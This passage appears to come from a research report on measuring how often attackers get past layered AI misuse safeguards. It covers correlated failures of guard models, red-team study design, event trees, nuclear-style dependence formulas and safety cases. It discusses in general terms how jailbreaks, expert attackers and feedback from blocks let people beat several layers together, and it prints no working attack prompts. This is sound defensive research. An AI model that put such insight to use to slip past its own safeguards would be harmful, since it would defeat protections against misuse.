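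*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) instead uses the effective number of votes to measure how much a panel gains from having more members. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with an expected rate of less than 0.1% for independent judges.

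Stacking guard models brings the same diminishing returns. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences on older and smaller models, without adapting the attacks to the defences. The best single answer-checking guard model cut the success of five selected attacks by an average of 71%. Two guards cut it by 84%, three by 87% and four by 88%. Multiplying the fractions of the original success that each of the four guards left would give 2.7%, but together they left 12.4%. The comparison is rough because these are averages over attacks and models, and an attack counts as successful if any of up to 80 attempts works.

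A check's miss rate alone isn't enough to tell how much it adds to other checks. When the developers extended Yang's rules to cover cloud systems, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Adding the original rules to three judges caught about 22 more dangerous actions on average, while adding a fourth judge caught about 6 more.

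These last figures count a check as missing an action if it refers the action to a human reviewer. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer stops them all and 9.8% if nobody does. Switching between the two definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A joint bypass rate for safeguards that include account monitoring or human review also needs a clear rule for counting flags, because a flag that nobody acts on doesn't stop an attacker.

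### Ways to measure a conditional rate

Neither experiment sent people through a series of safeguards, so neither measured the conditional bypass rate per attacker that a misuse estimate needs. The most direct method is to recruit a group, let everyone attack the first layer, and send those who get past it to the second. This captures selection and learning together, as they occur in a real attack, but the number of people falls quickly. In the example with 1,000 attackers, about 23 reach layer two and about 8 reach layer three.

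A sample of 23 people can be enough to show that the product rule is wrong. If 8 of them get past layer two, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional rate is about 16% to 57%, far above the marginal rate of 2.3%. But the interval is too wide to tell whether the product rule is off by a factor of 7 or 25. If 5 of those 8 also get past layer three, the interval for that layer's conditional rate is 24% to 91%.

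A developer can also switch off the earlier layers so that all 1,000 people attack layer two directly. This gives the marginal rate at which layer two fails, and shows how strong it would be if layer one failed completely. To learn how often the two layers fail together, the developer can have the same people attack layer one separately, with the order of the two tests randomized, and count how many of those who beat one also beat the other. Because everyone attacks layer two, the results don't depend on who got past layer one.

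The drawback is that people attacking a single layer can use prompts that the missing layers would have stopped, so their results correspond to Alotaibi and Ahmed's co-vulnerability. Outside testers also need the developer's help to run such a test. Luo and Han suggest that red-teaming programmes could let researchers control a model's internal safety settings.

The developer can also measure everyone's skill first, test each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of real attackers. Suppose the developer tests 100 people from each group in the example and no novice gets past any layer. The true rate at which novices get past each layer could still be as high as 3%. If the layers are independent for novices, an average of at most 0.03 out of 940 novices would get past all of them. If the same novices get past every layer, up to 28 would succeed. The developer therefore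 has to test whether failures are linked within each group as well as between groups.

Recruiting strong attackers solves most of the problem of too few people reaching the later layers. Of 100 experts with an 80% chance at each layer, about 80 reach layer two, 64 reach layer three and 51 get past all three. The developer would need about 7,600 recruits from the mixed population to get 64 people to layer three. The 95% interval for the experts' 51% success rate is roughly 41% to 61%, so about four to six of the ten experts in the example would get through.

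| Who takes part | At layer 1 | At layer 2 | At layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people from the mixed population, survivors sent on | 1,000 | 23 | 8 |
| 1,000 people from the mixed population, each layer tested alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 experts, survivors sent on | 100 | 80 | 64 |

Testing experts alone doesn't show how many real attackers are experts. The developer has to estimate that from other evidence, such as banned accounts or police investigations. The experts recruited for testing may also be less skilled than the best real attackers, which would make the measured rate too low even for experts.

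### When nobody gets through

A test in which every attacker fails doesn't prove that the bypass rate is zero. If n independent attackers all fail, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the formula for the upper limit, p, on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a small, early medical trial has had. For larger samples, p is about 3/n, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut only when n is above 30. With 8 survivors, the exact limit is 31%, while 3/n gives 37.5%.

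The same guide recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked before trusting a count of zero. For safeguards, that means asking about the testers' skill, effort and feedback. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule also works within subgroups, such as patients of different ages and sexes. A developer can likewise apply it separately to novices and experts.

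To show that a conditional bypass rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test about 300 people who have already beaten the earlier layers, and none of them can beat the next one. If the first layer lets through 2.27% of people, the developer needs about 13,200 recruits to find those 300. A stronger first layer raises the number of recruits needed, to 300,000 if it lets through 0.1%.

Counting attempts instead of attackers can make the upper limit misleadingly low. If 100 people each try 1,000 times and all fail, 3/n gives an upper limit of 0.003% per attempt, but only if the attempts are independent. The upper limit on the share of attackers who can get through is 3%, because only 100 people took part. Even if one person in 50 could get through every time, a group of 100 might easily include none of them.

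Estimating the rate of a rare failure precisely takes even more samples than setting an upper limit on it. *How many to sample?*, a paper on monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate of a bad outcome is 5%, researchers need a sample of 5,711 to bring the expected upper limit down to 5.5%. At a true rate of 1%, they need a sample of 29,799 to bring it down to 1.1%.

Joint failures of two strong layers are even rarer. Suppose each layer lets through 0.1% of attackers, so the product rule predicts one joint bypass per million attackers. If the true rate is ten times that, a test with 10,000 people has only about a 10% chance of producing a joint bypass. If it produces none, 3/n gives an upper limit of 0.03%, which is 300 times the product rule's figure, so the test can't rule out a tenfold error.

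Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with Llama-2. The search beat the bare model on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts. With so few successes, the agreement between runs against the bare model varied from 0.17 to 0.50. The agreement between the first two runs was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that, which would have confirmed the result from Vicuna. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, so that conclusion no longer held. Luo and Han's attacks almost never worked on the strongest commercial models in pilot runs, which left them nothing to compare, so they tested weaker models instead.

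A developer can lower a classifier's threshold until some attacks succeed, or give testers extra information and time, and then see how failures are linked. That link may change when the safeguards return to full strength, since Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two models and found that the same safeguard could help on one and not on the other. Before any such experiment, they suggest attacking the unprotected model and sending it harmless requests. If the attacks almost never work, or the model refuses nearly everything, testing combinations of safeguards on it will produce too little variation to measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed leave open how to measure joint failures of safeguards that rarely fail.

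## Putting conditional bypass rates into risk models and safety cases

Developers have to include their estimates of conditional bypass rates in the calculations that help decide whether a model is safe to release. Risk analysts already use two suitable tools, event trees and Bayesian networks. An event tree follows an attack step by step, branches wherever things could go differently, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. A Bayesian network represents the same calculation as a diagram, with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables affect which. Both tools make the same error as the product rule if every attacker is given the same probabilities, so the calculation has to start with who is attacking.

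### An event tree split by attacker

In the example with 1,000 attackers, the tree first splits them into novices, skilled attackers and experts, each with their own bypass rate at every layer. It then splits by whether the attacker has a working jailbreak that someone else found. In the sharing model, 5% × 20% = 1% of attackers come across a published jailbreak while it still works, and it gets 90% of them past all three layers. The other 99% rely on their own methods.

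| | Attackers | Get through with a borrowed jailbreak | Get through by their own methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 940 | 8.5 | 0.0001 | 8.5 |
| Skilled | 50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Experts | 10 | 0.09 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

Multiplying along a branch is justified here because everyone in a group has the same chances and one layer's outcome doesn't affect the next. Real groups are more varied. If some experts have a tool that gets past both the refusals and the classifiers, the expert branch needs to be split again into those who have the tool and those who don't. Any other fact that changes an attacker's odds at several layers calls for a similar split.

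The tree also has to match the way the safeguards connect. In Anthropic's two-classifier system, for instance, the more accurate classifier checks only what the small screening classifier flags, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. If each misses 2% of attacks independently, the share that gets through is 2% + 98% × 2%, or about 4%, not the 0.04% that the product rule gives. Shared blind spots help in this arrangement, because if both classifiers miss the same attacks, only 2% get through. The developer can reduce the problem by making the small classifier flag anything slightly doubtful, but the accurate one then has to run more often.

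### The same calculation as a Bayesian network

The equivalent network has a node for the attacker's skill, a node for whether the attacker has a borrowed jailbreak that works, and a node for each layer. Arrows run from the skill and jailbreak nodes to every layer. If t is the attacker's skill group and j is either "has a jailbreak" or "doesn't", the joint bypass rate is

P(all) = Σ P(t) P(j) × P(1 given t, j) × P(2 given t, j) × P(3 given t, j),

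where the sum covers every combination of t and j. Deleting the skill and jailbreak nodes leaves the product rule. An arrow from layer 1 to layer 2 would add learning, since an attacker's chance at layer 2 would then also depend on what happened at layer 1.

Developers can also use a network to infer the causes of an event. If they discover that someone got past all three layers, the chance that the person used the borrowed jailbreak is 9.0 out of 14.5, or 62%. That figure is an average over the year. The chance is about 98% during the 18 days when the jailbreak works and zero on any other day, so staff who know whether it was working can respond very differently to the same alert.

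For this reason, the network should use the same value for all attackers at a given time when it represents whether a jailbreak is circulating. Drawing that value separately for each attacker would get the yearly average right but hide the bad weeks and the years without any published jailbreak.

### Where effort pays

Splitting attackers into groups shows which improvement prevents the most harm. The table changes one thing in the example at a time. The marginal rate is for the layer that the developer improves.

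| Change | Marginal bypass rate of that layer | Get through, no shared jailbreak | Get through, one shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27% | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Halve the novices' rate at one layer | 2.04% | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Halve the skilled attackers' rate at one layer | 1.77% | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| Halve the experts' rate at one layer | 1.87% | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Repair the shared jailbreak in 9 days instead of 18 | 2.27% | 5.5 | 10.0 |

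Halving the experts' rate at a single layer prevents about 2.6 of the 5.5 bypasses, while halving the novices' rate prevents fewer than one in ten thousand. A team that judged its work by the marginal rate would improve the layer against skilled attackers, which prevents only 0.2 bypasses. Once a jailbreak is in circulation, repairing it sooner is the best option in the table, though this doesn't change the layer's measured rate.

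These results depend on how many experts there are, which is hard to know. If there are 20 experts instead of 10 and no shared jailbreak, 10.6 people get through, compared with 3.0 if there are five. A risk estimate should give results for a plausible range of expert numbers, because testing on recruits can't narrow that range.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have simpler ways to allow for dependence when they can't model its cause. The beta factor, a common method for redundant equipment such as backup pumps, assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all of the components at once. The rest are independent. For n components that each fail with probability Q, the chance that they all fail is

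βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n.

Engineers without data for their own equipment often start with a β of about 10%. In the example, Q is 2.27%, so a β of 10% gives 2.3 people past all three layers. The product rule gives 0.012, and the correct figure is 5.5. Even a rough allowance for a common cause therefore reduces the underestimate from a factor of about 470 to about 2.4.

But the beta factor treats dependence as all or nothing, whereas attackers have different degrees of skill. To match the first two layers of the example, β must be 36%. Using the same β for all three layers predicts that 8.2 people get through, about one and a half times too many, because the formula assumes that a cause that has beaten two layers is certain to beat the next. Under that assumption, each new layer soon adds almost no protection, whereas in the example each one still stops some experts.

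The method needs a single value of Q, so an analyst whose layers differ in strength must choose which rate to use. It also doesn't show who gets through, so it can't produce the table of improvements.

### Dependence levels from nuclear safety

Estimating human error in nuclear plants is a closer parallel. An operator who has misread one gauge may misread the next for the same reason, such as stress or a wrong idea of what is happening. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) covers this in its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst judges how closely two tasks are related, picks one of five levels of dependence, and uses that level's formula to calculate the chance of a second error after a first.

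*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. The table applies them to the example, treating a bypass as an error by the safeguard, with p as the next layer's marginal bypass rate, 2.27%.

| Level of dependence | Formula for the next layer's rate | Result | People past all three layers |
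|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 2.3% | 0.012 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 7.2% | 0.12 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 16% | 0.6 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 51% | 5.9 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 22.7 |

Assuming high dependence happens to give a result close to the correct 5.5, but an analyst who judged the dependence moderate would get a tenth as many. The choice of level affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and the levels are arbitrary. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the numbers in the formulas and recommended updating them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

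All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)p, where a is the degree of dependence. The value of a is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. When two layers have the same marginal rate, a equals the correlation ρ in Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula. In the example, a is 36% at the second layer and 65% at the third, so no single level describes both. Dependence grows because each layer raises the share of experts among the remaining attackers.

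Yang and Park show how to estimate a from data instead of judging it. For attackers, if w people get past layer 1 and m of those also get past layer 2,

a = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p)).

If 23 people get past layer 1 and 8 of those get past layer 2, as in an earlier test of the example, a is 33%. The confidence interval for those 8 successes puts a between about 14% and 56%, which covers both the moderate and the high level.

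Yang and Park's own data have the same weakness. Student operators ran a reactor start-up on a simulator, with 12 to 16 attempts at each of eight pairs of tasks. Both tasks failed in only one or two attempts per pair. Yang and Park's estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100%. They describe the analysis as preliminary and take the wide range as evidence that a single level can't represent every pair.

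Even at low dependence, the formulas also can't give a rate below 5% for the next layer. If 300 people who had beaten layer 1 all failed at layer 2, the developer could show that the conditional rate is below 1%, and should use that result instead of the formula. The formulas also can't represent layers that work better together than independent ones, because the lowest level is zero dependence. An operator who has just failed to start one pump, for example, might take more care over the next. When Yang and Park find a second error less likely after a first, they set a to zero.

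The formulas can give impossible answers. Suppose layer 1 lets through 50% of attackers and layer 2 lets through 1%. The high-dependence formula gives a conditional bypass rate of 50.5% at layer 2, so about 25% of attackers would get past both layers, even though only 1% can get past layer 2. Starting with the stricter layer avoids this. The conditional rate at the weaker layer is then 75%, and 0.75% of attackers get past both.

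Some analyses also set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors, so that multiplying many probabilities can't produce a tiny number. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) think the minimum may originally have been meant to prompt analysts to look for dependence they had overlooked, though people have often treated it as an absolute limit. For AI safeguards, the minimum seems more useful as a prompt. A joint bypass rate of one in a million should make a developer look for attackers or techniques that the calculation leaves out. Raising the rate to a fixed minimum would hide any such omission.

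Corrections like these are sensitive to details that look minor, such as the choice of scale. *CivicShield*'s correction is halfway between independence and full dependence on a logarithmic scale, which gives one in 10,000 for three layers with 1% bypass rates. THERP's high dependence level is also halfway, but on a linear scale, and gives about one in 400 for the same layers. If a report gives no further detail, "50% dependence" could refer to either.

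### A published model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built one of the most detailed public models of misuse risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They then estimated how much each figure would rise if attackers had AI systems that could solve harder problems on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

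To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. They keep only the tactics whose failure would ruin the whole attack, so an attacker must succeed at every one. The calculation uses the chain rule. Experts estimate

P(success at this tactic given success at the previous one, B),

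where B is the benchmark score, and the model multiplies these conditional probabilities together.

This is much better than multiplying marginal rates, but it works only if the experts estimate each rate for the right group of attackers. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous tactic is enough, because an attack that fails at any tactic fails completely. That is true if "success at the previous tactic" means that the attacker has also succeeded at every tactic before it. But an expert could easily take it to include anyone able to carry out the previous tactic, even those who would have failed earlier. In the example with 1,000 attackers, 66% of those who beat layers 1 and 2 also beat layer 3, but only 37% of everyone who could beat layer 2 do. Using 37% at both later layers would give an estimate of 3.1 attackers beating all three layers instead of 5.5.

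Like attacker skill, the benchmark score is a shared cause of success, because a better AI system helps at several tactics. Murray and colleagues note that conditioning on the score helps to capture the link between them. But everyone in a scenario has the same AI system, so the score can't represent differences between attackers. The choice of scenarios captures some of those differences, since each scenario has one level of attacker on a five-step scale from hobbyists to leading state hackers. The scenarios are in effect an event tree already split by skill, which leaves the variation within each level to account for.

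Other simplifications have smaller or opposite effects. When an attacker can use either of two techniques, Murray and colleagues combine the techniques' success rates as if they were independent. If each works 30% of the time, this gives a 51% chance that at least one works. But if the same attackers succeed at both, the true figure is 30%, so assuming independence overstates the risk. They also ask experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic in an attack, partly because a method that has worked once is more likely to work again.

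The model represents each expert's uncertainty about a probability with a beta distribution. Earlier, the same kind of distribution described how attackers' chances differ, but here a wide curve means that the expert is unsure of the rate. Each run of the simulation takes all its estimates from a single expert, so if that expert thinks attackers are strong at every step, the whole calculation reflects that view.

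Dividing attackers into finer groups would require more expert estimates. For one ransomware scenario, each expert provided 50 sets of estimates, and the process takes weeks or months. Splitting that scenario's attackers into three groups would require 150 sets from each expert. The estimates are also uncertain for reasons unrelated to dependence. Human experts' estimates of how much AI adds to total risk could be more than ten times those of a language model playing the experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

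The model doesn't cover safeguards. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. A developer that multiplied its joint bypass rate by the model's chance of a successful attack would bring back the product rule when combining the two calculations.

Suppose that, after getting through the safeguards, novices succeed at the hacking itself 1% of the time, skilled attackers 10% and experts 50%. Most of the 5.5 people who get through are experts, so the expected number of successful attacks is 2.6. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.9%, the average success rate over all 1,000 attackers, would give only 0.11, and the correct figure is about 24 times higher. The developer can avoid this error by calculating how many attackers get through at each skill level and using each number in the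 scenario for that level.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. The developer hires red-teamers to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate to model how much the extra effort would deter misuse. The developer keeps updating the result after release to respond to new threats.

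With this approach, the developer doesn't have to multiply the layers' bypass rates, because red-teamers can attack all the layers together and measure the total effort. That measurement already includes the effect of dependence between the layers. Dependence can still affect the estimate later, when the developer combines the effort needed with the chance that an attacker does harm.

Suppose that evading the safeguards takes 30 hours and 1% of attackers would persist for that long. If 2% of all attackers could do the laboratory work that follows, multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.02% would succeed at both. But people who persist with a jailbreak for 30 hours may also persist in the laboratory. If 20% of them could do the work, 0.2% of attackers would succeed, ten times as many. The safety case therefore needs an estimate of laboratory ability among people willing to spend 30 hours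 on a jailbreak, and red-teamers at least as good as the attackers it is meant to cover.

Some developers' policies already give reason to measure conditional bypass rates. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 called for safeguards on its more dangerous models to be built as a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that might get past the earlier ones. It also called for red-teaming of the deployed system and prompt repair of vulnerabilities exposed by successful attacks. The best evidence for the first requirement is how each layer performs on attempts that got past the layers before it, which is much stronger evidence than a high block rate on a general list of attacks.

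OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers with the same aim, and a measured correlation or conditional bypass rate would show whether this worked. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they are sufficient, and plan how to reassess them after release. A developer following these principles could state the requirement as a joint bypass rate for a named group of attackers, which would clarify what evidence would count.

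A safety case built on the event tree would make separate claims about:

- how many attackers there are at each level of skill, with a range
- how often people at each level get past the whole set of safeguards, given a stated amount of time and feedback
- how long a published jailbreak would keep working, and how many people would find it in that time
- how often each layer stops people who have beaten the earlier ones, and how many such people the developer tested

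Outsiders could then dispute one claim without rejecting the rest. The case should also state when it stops holding. In the example, an average of 14.5 people get through in a year with one published jailbreak, but 9 of them get through within 18 days. A developer who had argued that fewer than 20 a year was acceptable would have to decide in advance whether 9 in 18 days is also acceptable.

### Can anyone assign probabilities to an intelligent attacker?

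All of these methods need probabilities for what attackers will do. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that such probabilities can be worse than useless. They were criticising a formula promoted by the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Engineers developed this kind of assessment for machine failures, which don't change in response to the assessment as attackers' plans can.

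An attacker who sees a risk ranking might use it to choose an attack, and that choice can affect whether the ranking is correct. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender will have prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work. Choosing the middle one makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might try whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct. A developer who publishes bypass rates for each layer also helps attackers choose.

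Attackers do their own research, so keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, so a defender using a simple analysis would spend the whole budget on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and switch to A. Defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget would save 576,000.

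They also describe an attacker's patience as a hidden variable. Someone who waits until an attack is likely to work will succeed more often than someone who doesn't, so the probability of success isn't fixed. The sharing model has this weakness. In that model, one published jailbreak lets 8.5 novices through if they attack at random times, and 169 if they wait for a jailbreak to appear.

Their most relevant example uses attackers of different skill. The figures are invented.

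| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both kinds of attacker, and it looks safe in the totals only because elite attackers have rarely tried it. A developer relying on the totals would strengthen the defences against A, but if that pushed attackers towards B, more attacks would succeed.

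Splitting attackers by skill would fix this example, but Brown and Cox describe a defender who doesn't know there are two groups. In a reply to critics, they argue that asking analysts to imagine what attackers know doesn't help when the attackers know things the analysts don't. An event tree likewise covers only the groups and techniques that analysts have thought of.

Littlewood and Strigini answered a more general form of the objection in 2004. They argued that probability describes the defender's uncertainty, so it applies however deliberate the attack is. They compared the objection to engineers' earlier mistake of thinking that probability didn't apply to software failures, because a bug fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Nobody knows when those conditions will next occur, so the failures are still uncertain.

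Littlewood and Strigini accept that their argument shows it makes sense to use probabilities but doesn't show that anyone can estimate them well. They think data could support forecasts about vandalism by large crowds, but that extrapolation would be close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. They find probabilities useful mainly for comparing designs and for setting out an expert's reasoning so that others can challenge it. They also ask how anyone could judge a system "sufficiently secure" without at least informal reasoning of this kind.

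Brown and Cox also recommend a calculation, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence whose worst result across them is least bad. In the example, suppose the developer can halve either the experts' bypass rate at one layer or the time it takes to repair jailbreaks, but not both, and considers two possible years.

| Number who get through | 20 experts, no published jailbreak | 2 experts, two published jailbreaks |
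|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| Halve the experts' rate at one layer | 5.5 | 18.9 |
| Halve the repair time | 10.6 | 10.4 |

Faster repair has the better worst case, 10.6 against 18.9, although it prevents nothing in the first year. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely each year is, but someone still has to decide which years to include, and a more extreme number of experts would reverse the answer. Bypass rates for a skilled group that is free to choose its methods are a sounder input to this kind of calculation than guesses about which method attackers will prefer.

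### Designing layers for the people who reach them

A later layer should work best against the attacks that beat the earlier ones. Suppose refusals let through 1% of attacks, and a developer is choosing between two classifiers. The first misses 1% of all attacks but 80% of those that beat the refusals. The second misses 10% of all attacks but only 40% of those that beat the refusals. With the first classifier, 0.8% of attacks get past both layers, compared with 0.4% with the second, so the second halves the number of bypasses even though it misses ten times as many attacks overall. The developer should therefore tune the classifier on attacks that have beaten the refusals, but keep some of them back for testing, because the next attacker may use a different method.

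Attackers should also learn as little as possible from failure. If the system gives the same reply after the same delay whichever layer blocked a request, attackers find it harder to beat the layers one at a time. However, legitimate users also can't tell what to change when a harmless request is blocked.

Delaying bans keeps attackers from learning which message gave them away, but it is riskier because it gives them more attempts. Over ten extra attempts, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance. A developer could block the account's dangerous requests immediately and delay only the ban notice.

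Keeping the overall strength of the safeguards secret is less useful. In Brown and Cox's example with two attacks, an attacker who could research both would learn that neither would work 28% of the time, and would then give up. Publishing credible evidence that the whole system is hard to beat may deter attackers in the same way, without showing them which layer to work on.

Finally, developers should plan for a circulating jailbreak before one appears. They can rehearse by giving ordinary testers a jailbreak that already beats the refusals and classifiers, then measuring what the remaining safeguards stop and how quickly staff notice.

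Layers that don't depend on the wording of a request are likely to do better in the rehearsal. In the example with a published jailbreak, suppose the developer adds a fourth classifier as strict as the others, with a marginal bypass rate of 2.3%. If the jailbreak also gets past it, 13.1 people still get through, down from 14.5. Suppose the developer instead adds an identity check that lets through 20% of novices, 50% of skilled attackers and 80% of experts. Its marginal bypass rate is 22%, almost ten times the classifier's, but a borrowed prompt doesn't help anyone pass it, and only 6.2 people get through.
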